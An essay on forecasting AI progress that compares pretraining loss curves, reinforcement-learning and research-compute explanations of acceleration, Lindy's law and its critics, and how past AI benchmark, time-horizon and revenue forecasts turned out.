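In November 2026 OpenAI released a series that avoids benchmarks altogether. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well OpenAI's models did this, starting with GPT-3.5. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the probability the model gave to each correct next token, finds the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

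**loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)**

A lower loss means better prediction. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40 per cent for the correct token. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47 per cent.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the OpenAI series, leaving out OpenAI's latest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

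Anthropic published its own curve two weeks later, and it bends much less. In the figures that 机器之心 reproduces, the loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or 0.018 a year. It then fell to 0.225 in November 2026, or 0.031 a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. The true speedup may be smaller, because the last point is an unreleased internal model and the earlier ones are public models.

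Each company measures loss on its own test text, so losses from different companies are not comparable. Within a company, though, they show that pretraining and capability are only loosely connected. The next table compares these losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
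| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly moved. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, produced nearly all of that gain. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 but scored much lower. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss fell several times faster, but according to 机器之心's account of METR's analysis, its capability index did not speed up as much. A forecaster who assumed a fixed relationship between loss and capability would have been wrong in both periods.

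The sharp bend in OpenAI's curve may be partly an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Larger tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the newer models would look worse than they were, and the curve before 2026 would look too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord also doubts the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the test text is small. All of the text comes from OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code could improve on it without improving as much elsewhere. These flaws could exaggerate the bend, but a change of tokens in 2024 can't explain a fall during 2026.

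Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company found better methods or trained larger models. Anthropic's disclosures are more informative on this question. Its loss fell throughout 2026 while most of its models stayed under 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability.

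A forecast from this curve also depends on whether it uses the rate of improvement from before or after the bend. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Its internal model was at 0.732 in November 2026. The loss would enter that range in two and a half months at the new rate, or in about a year and a half at the old one. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, because some of any text is unpredictable, which sets a minimum loss.

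### Whether reinforcement learning was a one-time gain

If reinforcement learning drove the gains of 2024 and 2025, the slope from those years may be too steep to extend. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* explains that developers had spent little compute on reinforcement learning and could increase it very quickly until it matched pretraining. If total training compute grows 4.4-fold a year and reinforcement learning's share rises from 1 to 50 per cent in two years, compute for reinforcement learning grows 31-fold a year. Once its share stops rising, it can grow only as fast as the total. The essay estimated that this rapid increase would bring later capabilities forward by less than a year, after which the old trend would resume.

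Capabilities did speed up at about the right time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40 per cent in October 2024. The predicted return to the old slope has been slower to appear. METR's estimates rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 six months later, doubling about every 104 days.

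nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a version of the argument that accounts for this delay. In a comment from late 2026, nostalgebraist separates the frontier by company. The 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor. The frontier has not sped up twice to reach four times its original pace. Anthropic's recent acceleration might then be the reinforcement-learning gain arriving a year late, with no need for AI research assistants to explain it.

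This is another reason not to multiply the two speed-ups together. It is less convincing as a full explanation of Anthropic's case, because the company's base models also improved over the same period, with their loss falling from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. It also doesn't show that progress will return to its old pace. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's progress stayed on the steeper line after its break, whereas a single transfer of compute should have produced a burst followed by a slowdown.

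The loss curves suggest that one-time gains can follow one another. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all its progress over almost three years came from training done after pretraining. Pretraining then began to improve quickly just as reinforcement learning had lost its early advantage of starting from almost nothing. A forecaster who had correctly identified reinforcement learning's early gain as one-time, and predicted a slowdown for 2026, would have missed the pretraining gains that replaced it.

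### Whether AI-assisted research can hold the slope

AI could be the next source of growth. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going by hiring more and more researchers, and AI companies may be able to run more and more copies of their models instead. AI already seems to be helping. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. However, merging more code is not the same as finding better algorithms. METR's assessment of Anthropic provides more direct evidence. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, though the cause of the speed-up is disputed.

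Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's analysis gives AI too much of the credit. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to buy more. Tadepalli uses this relationship:

**software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵**

If AI makes the research staff four times as productive and research compute stays the same, progress is 2.1 times as fast. If research compute also quadruples, progress is four times as fast. When Tadepalli includes the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80 per cent to less than half. One could reply that the company bought those chips because AI had made them more useful, so part of their effect should also be attributed to AI. The distinction matters for forecasting because the part of the acceleration that came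 from chips will slow if the supply of chips does.

Whether AI assistance could make progress accelerate without more chips depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Researchers summarise this in one ratio:

**r = growth in algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth in research inputs**

Whether AI can keep accelerating its own research depends on how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If that number is above 1, the better AI supplies more research effort and each round of improvement comes faster than the last. If it is below 1, each round is weaker and the acceleration dies out. Ho reports that published estimates lie on both sides of 1.

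Estimates of r are bound to differ, because efficiency is so hard to measure. Suppose research inputs grow fourfold a year, or by two doublings. The older estimate of efficiency, in which compute needs halve every eight months, gives an r of 0.75. The LSTM study's 2.23-fold rate gives 0.58, the sixfold estimate gives 1.3, and Ho's tenfold guess gives 1.7. Even Davidson's modest correction for scale could determine whether r exceeds 1. The fall from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold in that example cuts the growth rate by about a quarter, which is enough to take an r of 1.3 to just under 1.

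This range is too wide to justify assuming self-accelerating progress in a central forecast, but its values are high enough that self-acceleration remains possible. A moderate case requires much weaker evidence, because AI assistance can offset part of a slowdown in compute even if r is below 1. By Tadepalli's figures, though, nearly half of research progress depends on the same chips that training runs need.

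## Estimating how long a trend has left when its causes are unknown

A forecaster who trusts no model of what drives AI progress can still estimate how long a trend has left from how long it has lasted. A rule often called Lindy's law uses that duration alone and predicts that the trend will last about as long again. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) traces the name to a 1964 article about comedians at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. Nassim Taleb later popularised the rule with the example of a book that has been in print for forty years and can be expected to stay in print for another forty.

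### Gott's argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He had no reason to think he had come at a special moment, so he assumed a 50 per cent chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. If he had come at the start of that middle half, the Wall would have three times its current age left, and if he had come at the end, a third of its current age, so he gave it a 50 per cent chance of standing for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

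The same reasoning works for a trend that has lasted T years. If the present is a random moment in its life, the share of that life already over is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The trend ends within the next t years only if that share is above T ÷ (T + t). Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability:

**chance of an end within t years = t ÷ (T + t)**

When t equals T, the chance is 50 per cent, so the median remaining life is the trend's present age.

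Gott tested the method on the 44 New York plays running on the day his paper appeared. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within the method's 95 per cent ranges. Gott's *Space Longevity* reports a success rate of 94.55 per cent for 313 world leaders in power that day, with one case undecided. These results are less impressive because the ranges are so wide. The 95 per cent range for the time remaining runs from a thirty-ninth of the present age to 39 times that age, or about two months to 273 years for a seven-year-old trend.

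### Alexander's application to AI

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied the rule to AI in May 2026. Most people date the current era of scaling up models from 2019, though he admits the date is somewhat arbitrary. That made the trend seven years old, so its chance of ending within two years was 2 ÷ (7 + 2), or 22 per cent. Alexander prefers to model the process itself and offers the rule only as a default for people who reject such models.

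The result depends almost entirely on the start date. If the trend began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, it was about 2.25 years old in December 2026, and its chance of ending within two years was 2 ÷ (2.25 + 2), or 47 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists landmarks on the way to today's language models. The next table uses three of them as other possible start dates and gives ages in whole years for every start before 2024.

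| Start of the trend | Age in December 2026 | Chance of an end within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% | 24% |
| The Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 36% |
| Scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 33% | 56% |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 | 2.25 years | 47% | 69% |
| Faster progress at Anthropic, October 2025 | 1.2 years | 63% | 81% |

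Alexander describes the rule as saying that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it already has. That is true of the median, but the mean is infinite under this distribution. A seven-year-old trend has a 10 per cent chance of lasting at least 63 more years and a 1 per cent chance of lasting at least 693. The next 63 years add about 16 years to the mean, the 630 years after that add another 16, and the total grows without limit.

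Ord shows that a mean remaining lifetime equal to the present age, T, requires a different distribution, in which the chance of surviving t more years is (T ÷ (T + t))². A seven-year-old trend would then have a 40 per cent chance of ending within two years and a median of 2.9 years left. A forecaster who uses the rule therefore has to say whether "about as long again" refers to the median or the mean.

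### Whether the present is a random moment

Gott himself warned against going to a wedding and announcing, one minute after the vows, that the marriage will probably be over within 39 minutes. Monton and Kierland (2006) explain in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* that the guests came to see the marriage begin, so they would have found it one minute old however long it was going to last, and its age is no evidence of how long that will be.

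Trend forecasts have a similar problem, because people study a trend when it looks striking. Researchers look for an acceleration soon after the data first suggest one, so the accelerations they examine tend to be young. Attention can also come late, as when investors in Chan and colleagues' sample paid high prices for fast-growing companies only after five good years.

The estimate can change greatly depending on when people notice a trend. If they noticed trends only in the second half of their duration, a seven-year-old trend would have a 44 per cent chance of ending within two years, twice what the rule gives. If they noticed trends only in the first half, the chance would be zero, because the trend would have at least seven more years to run. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth for AI.

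### What counts as the same trend

Alexander also words the rule as saying that the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape is the time since it last did. Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures sped up in 2024, so by that standard the count should start then rather than in 2019.

Someone asking when AI will stop improving can reasonably count from 2019 or even 2010, but someone extending the steep slope of the past two years should count from 2024. If that slope ends, progress may return to its earlier rate or speed up again, since the formula gives the chance of a change but not its direction.

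Overlapping trends cause a deeper problem. Weatherson (2007), in *Against the Copernicans*, imagines two plays, one of which has been running longer. Both have been running together for exactly as long as the newer play has been running, so the rule gives "both keep running" the same chance as "the newer play keeps running". This implies that the older play is certain to keep running as long as the newer one does, which is absurd.

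The same thing happens with AI. Suppose growth in training compute is seven years old and gains from reasoning training are 2.25 years old. The rule gives the first trend a 78 per cent chance of lasting two more years and the second a 53 per cent chance. It gives a 53 per cent chance that both will last, but if they were independent the chance would be 41 per cent. One of Weatherson's readers replied that the rule can apply to each play separately but not to the combination. That reply offers little help with AI capability, which is itself a combination of spending, hardware and algorithms.

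### When a limit is known

By 1999, processor clock speeds had been rising for 28 years, so the rule gave the trend a 15 per cent chance of ending within five years. Engineers who knew about the heat problem had better information, and the trend ended in 2004.

A forecaster can include such a limit as a maximum total life, M:

**chance of an end within t years = (1/T − 1/(T + t)) ÷ (1/T − 1/M)**

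If AI companies could keep raising their spending on training runs at the current rate for at most five more years, a trend that is already seven years old could last no more than 12 years in total, so M would be 12. The chance of the trend ending within two years would rise from 22 to 53 per cent, and its median remaining life would fall from seven years to 1.8.

This adjustment is still crude, because it makes an early end more likely than an end close to the limit. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) gives the example of a 30-minute timer that has been ticking for 20 minutes, and so will stop in exactly ten. Gott's formula gives it an even chance of running for at least another 20 minutes, and adding the maximum would still spread the probability of its stopping over the remaining ten. Someone who understands a limit well should forecast from the limit rather than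 from the trend's age.

### Caves's criticism and the replies

Carlton Caves, a physicist, also argues that Gott's derivation fails even without a known limit. Half of all things in progress at a random moment are in the first half of their lives. That is true whatever their lifespans, but it helps only someone who does not know how old a particular thing is. Once its age is known, the relevant comparison is with things that have reached the same age:

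**chance of lasting t more years = share that last at least T + t years ÷ share that last at least T years**

This formula reproduces Gott's rule only if the share of things that last at least T years is proportional to 1/T. Doubling T must then halve that share, whether T is 10 years or 10 centuries.

To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. Gott's rule gives every dog an even chance of living to twice its present age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live that long. If the rule was right, Gott could expect to win $3,000 overall. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole sample. Caves (2008), a follow-up with the same title, reports that all six dogs had died and that Caves would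 have won every bet.

Monton and Kierland reply that Caves attacks a claim Gott did not make, since Gott says that data on lifespans should override his rule. That is a fair answer about the dogs, whose lifespans are well known. But Gott also applied the rule to himself at age 46, and human lifespans are even better documented.

The more technical dispute is about how likely we are to come across long-lived things. Something that lasts 100 years is ten times as likely to be in progress at a random moment as something that lasts 10, but once we find it, it is only a tenth as likely to be in any particular year of its life. Caves argues that these two effects cancel out, so knowing a thing's age only rules out shorter lifespans. Monton and Kierland answer that a forecaster can start from ignorance about the lifespans of things that exist now. That starting assumption already allows for long-lived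 things being easier to find, and Gott's rule follows from it.

Caves is right that a forecaster who observes something at a random moment also needs an assumption about lifespans to predict how long it will last. The replies support a weaker claim, that age is often evidence of how much time is left. A marriage that has lasted decades will probably outlast one that began a few weeks ago, even though Gott's formula is wrong for both. Caves accepts Gott's formula as the best available rule when nobody can identify a typical timescale.

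### A constant yearly chance of a break

The main alternative is to assume that a trend has the same chance of breaking every year, however old it is. Radioactive atoms decay this way. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of a break within t years is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ.

The table compares the two approaches for a two-year-old trend and a forty-year-old one. It uses a 3 per cent yearly chance of a break, close to the rate of 0.3 breaks per decade in the eight technology histories above.

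| | Lindy's law, 2-year-old trend | Lindy's law, 40-year-old trend | 3% a year, either trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break within 2 years | 50% | 5% | 6% |
| Break within 10 years | 83% | 20% | 26% |
| Break within 40 years | 95% | 50% | 70% |
| Median remaining life | 2 years | 40 years | 23 years |

Lindy's law and the constant-chance forecast nearly agree about the old trend over the next ten years but disagree sharply about the young trend. If it survives another two years, its chance of breaking in the following two falls from 50 to 33 per cent under Lindy's law but stays at 6 per cent under the constant-chance forecast.

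For very old things, Lindy's law gives a higher chance of survival than assuming a constant risk of ending. Caves gives the example of the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Lindy's law gives it a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 123 years, compared with 13 per cent if it faces a constant risk of closure averaging one in 60 a year. A formula halfway between the two gives 30 per cent.

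Ord shows that the two approaches are compatible if the yearly chance is constant but unknown. Every year a trend survives is evidence that its chance of breaking is low, so the estimate falls even though the trend itself has not become any sturdier. If k is the rate of breaks and is equally likely to have any value from 0 to K, the average chance of surviving T years is:

**(1 − e^(−KT)) ÷ KT**

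Once KT is large, this is close to 1 ÷ KT, the pattern Gott's rule requires. Laplace's rule of succession, now two centuries old, similarly gives the chance that an unbroken run of n years ends in the next one as 1 ÷ (n + 2). For a seven-year-old trend, that is 11 per cent for the next year and 20 per cent over two years, close to Alexander's 22 per cent. *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2022) also judges Gott's arguments flawed but finds one of his conclusions plausible and equivalent to Laplace's rule.

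A constant yearly chance of ending is therefore defensible when the rate is known from past cases and older cases are no less likely to end than younger ones. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) describes how to check the second condition by plotting how many cases survive to each age. If the points form a straight line when only the number of survivors is on a logarithmic scale, the chance of ending is constant. If they form a straight line only when age is on a logarithmic scale too, older cases are less likely to end, as Lindy's law assumes. Species of even-toed hoofed mammals, the group that includes deer and pigs, fit the constant pattern. There is no comparable dataset for technology trends, so the 3 per cent figure is only an illustration.

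Lindy's law is defensible when a forecaster knows neither a typical lifespan nor a limit for the trend, noticed it for a reason other than its age, and chose its start date before seeing what the formula would give. AI does not fully meet these conditions, because its growth depends on spending and chip supplies that cannot keep multiplying every year. Ord notes that the Lindy effect fades once the chance of a break has a known minimum. For a trend dated from 2010, Lindy's law gives an 11 per cent chance of ending within two years. But a forecaster who is sure that financial limits alone create a risk of at least 10 per cent a year should put that two-year chance at 19 per cent or more, however old the trend is.

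## How earlier extrapolations of AI trends turned out

Some AI forecasts were for dates that have now passed, so we can check whether they were too high, too low or about right. We can then compare forecasters who extended the recent growth rate with those who discounted it or assumed it would rise. This helps to show whether extending recent growth calls for as much caution in AI as it does in company earnings.

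### Forecasts that discounted recent growth

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

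Two of Todd's own forecasts were far too low. The first was for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted a best score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. The second was for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Todd predicted 23 per cent by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

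Todd gives two reasons for underestimating progress. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old rate and the new one, which amounts to a shrinkage weight of 0.5. The faster rate continued. Second, Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

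The choice of scale matters more when a trend starts from a very low score. OpenAI's o3 raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent in December 2024, and a year later the best score was 40.7 per cent. Extending the 2025 pace by nine months gives a forecast for September 2026 of about 53 per cent if progress is measured in percentage points, or 55 per cent if it is measured in log-odds, which turn an S-shaped rise in scores into a straight line. The actual score was 94 per cent. Including o3's jump, which came within a month of the test's release, raises the forecasts to about 67 per cent using percentage points and 88 per cent using log-odds.

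In spring 2026, other forecasters still expected slower growth than the trend since 2023 implied. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Reaching 3.5 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling time of about 210 days, which is close to METR's long-run figure of 196 days and much longer than the 131 days measured since 2023. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos.

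The same experts did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so their forecasts implied that each doubling after 2026 would take more than two years. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of 2026 and thought in October that this was on track. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would grow from six hours to eight in less than two months.

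In January 2026, when the record 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast what it would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40, because recent growth might have been faster. Within weeks, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though with a very wide interval. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, METR had found recent models could complete tasks that take people about a work week, with task length doubling every 3.6 months.

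If that work week is a 50% horizon, it is about 40 hours, which is the top of Cotra's range and 1.7 times the median. That error is modest given how uncertain ErnestScribbler found individual horizons to be. Traders did worse in the prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*. In late 2025, their odds implied a median of about nine hours for models released by the end of August 2026, but Opus 4.6 passed that in February 2026.

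A forecast posted on LessWrong in early 2026 predicted a slowdown. Time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, which the forecaster attributed to a rapid increase in compute for reinforcement learning that could not continue for long. The forecaster expected the doubling time to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's 3.6-month doubling time is evidence against a return in 2026, but the horizon itself is less decisive. Starting from five hours in November 2025, doubling every 3.5 months would give 54 hours after a year, while a steady slide to seven-month doubling would give 30. A horizon of one work week, about 40 hours, falls between the two, and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. It is too early to judge the forecast for 2027.

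### Forecasts that came in high

The best-known aggressive forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. It predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 85 per cent, up from 72 per cent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the best actual score was 74.5 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.1.

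*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gives the same model a higher score, 80 per cent in August, and lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 82 per cent at the end of September. One of the scenario's co-authors, replying to *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), explained that "mid-2025" meant the end of August. Depending on which published score one accepts, the forecast was either ten points too high at that date or still three points too high a month later.

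Less committed forecasters made a similar error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people. Their median forecast for SWE-bench at the end of 2025 was 88 per cent, but the result was 80.9 per cent. OpenAI's o3 had just raised the record to 71.7 per cent, and some respondents argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores start to climb. Measured in log-odds from o3's score, models made about half the progress that the median forecast implied.

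On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, models made nearly twice the expected progress and scored 82 per cent against a forecast of 62. Judging by the respondents' explanations, Epoch AI thinks many had not extended the trend, or thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. The forecasts for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, were almost exactly right, but some forecasters overreacted to o3. Before o3 appeared, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 per cent below the eventual score, and afterwards it was about 10 per cent above.

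A forecast that growth will steepen can look accurate for a while and then go badly wrong. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project found that METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model. That trajectory reaches about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's November figure for the 50% horizon was one work week, a third of that, and the 80% horizon is normally much shorter than the 50% one. If Todd's estimate of six hours for the 80% horizon is right, the trajectory is about 20 times too high. Naam compares the scenario with the horizons OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies, and finds ratios of 111 and 114.

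Cotra's second forecast may also prove too high. In March 2026, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that AI agents would reach more than 100 hours on METR's kind of software task by the end of the year. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires a doubling every 107 days, about the pace between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. Reaching one work week, or about 40 hours, in November would be well short of that pace.

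AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd's favourable view of company leaders. Only one of its five settled predictions, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, came true. The four misses, which include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code, were all too optimistic. But a prediction that comes true six months late is a miss in the ledger and only a small error in Todd's review. The ledger also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than most.

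### Lines extended without adjustment

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides an unusually clean example of extension in its December 2025 projection of about 4.4 capability units by October 2028. The paper also gives a formula for converting capability, C, into a time horizon:

**time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)**

By November 2026 the projected line had reached about 3.35 units, which the formula converts to 39 hours, almost exactly a work week. Landing that close is partly luck, since the paper's interval for the growth rate, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, gives anything from 26 to 64 hours. Only 13 months of the three years have passed, and the horizon would have to double another five or six times. At 4.4 units the formula gives about 1,900 hours, nearly a year of full-time work, so the paper's figure of 17 weeks seems to count all 168 hours in a week.

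Extending past revenue growth gave a forecast that was too low. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, and many were extending growth of two- to threefold a year. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but threefold growth from the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. In 2026, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies may be too high.

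In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that exponential growth in computing would produce computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010 (Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, 2026). Computing power did keep growing exponentially, but Moravec inferred too much from that growth, and no machine had such general abilities in 2010.

### Earlier surveys and contests

Experts have not always underestimated AI. A 2016 survey asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall.

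Forecasts in the benchmark contests that followed were less accurate. In August 2021, professional forecasters in a contest commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted the best scores AI would reach by June 2022. They predicted about 13 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57 per cent on MMLU, the broad exam. The actual scores were 50 per cent on MATH and 68 per cent on MMLU. The forecasters had hardly any trend to extend for MATH, because it had come out only in 2021.

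*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of winning a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9 per cent. Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models had surprised most experts in both 2022 and 2023.

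Surveys about distant milestones were less accurate. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

### The forecasts side by side

The table classifies each forecast by comparing it with the growth rate in the year or two before it.

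| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Treatment of recent growth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 2025 | 94% by September 2026 | Discounted | Too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro: 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 2025 | 53% by end of 2025 | Discounted | Too low |
| Best 50% horizon by August 2026: about 9 hours (market) | Late 2025 | 12 hours by February | Discounted | Too low |
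| 50% horizon: 24 hours by end of 2026 (Cotra) | January 2026 | About a work week in November | Discounted | Too low |
| Return to seven-month doubling in 2026 or 2027 | Early 2026 | 3.6 months in November | Discounted | Too low so far |
| 80% horizon: about 3.5 hours by end of 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Discounted | Very probably too low |
| SWE-bench: 85% by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | 74.5% or 80% | Extended | Too high |
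| SWE-bench: 88% by end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Around start of 2025 | 80.9% | Extended | Too high |
| Three companies' revenue: $16bn by end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Around start of 2025 | $30.4bn | Extended | Too low |
| Capability: 4.4 units by October 2028 (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | December 2025 | Near the line in November 2026 | Extended | None so far |
| 50% horizon: over 100 hours by end of 2026 (Cotra) | March 2026 | About a work week in November | Extended | Probably too high |
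| Humanlike computers by about 2010 (Moravec) | 1988 | None by 2010 | Extended | Too high |
| 80% horizon: about 120 hours by end of 2026 (*AI 2027* model) | April 2025 | Under a work week in November | Steepened | Too high |

### Whether extension beat discounting

Every forecast in the table that discounted recent growth was too low or appears to be. The forecasts that extended recent growth were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, as one would expect from an unbiased method. Over horizons of about a year, then, simply extending recent growth worked better than discounting it.

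However, many of those who discounted the recent trend were also extrapolating, but from an older trend. Starting from a time horizon of five hours in November 2025, METR's growth rate since 2019 gives 18 hours a year later, its rate since 2023 gives 34 hours, and its rate since 2024 gives 86 hours. The actual time horizon was about 40 hours, more than double the lowest projection and less than half the highest.

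The case for a high shrinkage weight therefore depends on which growth rate counts as recent. Going from five hours to 40 in a year takes three doublings. A forecaster using the rate since 2019 as the reference average would have needed a weight of 1.2 on the rate since 2023 to predict that growth, but only 0.5 on the rate since 2024.

Extending past trends worked best on broad capability scales. It gave forecasts that were too high for SWE-bench, where scores were already above 70 per cent, and extending only the growth of 2025 would have given a forecast far too low for FrontierMath in 2026. Benchmark trends were also a poor guide to effects outside the tests. Most forecasters correctly expected little visible impact on employment or economic output by 2026, despite fast progress on benchmarks. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's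 most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did.

There is very little evidence on how forecasts over longer periods turned out. Sarma and colleagues note that too few forecasts have resolved to check forecasters' calibration, and that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A benchmark will therefore usually saturate before a five-year forecast of its score comes due. Moravec's forecast covered 22 years, but it was about a broad ability rather than a measured series.

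Forecasters judged their own uncertainty better on some questions than on others. In Epoch AI's survey, the 80% intervals contained the true value a respectable 70 to 87% of the time on the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for 90% intervals on questions about 2027 and found them badly overconfident. On one question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could fall within more than half of them.

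### How few independent tests there are

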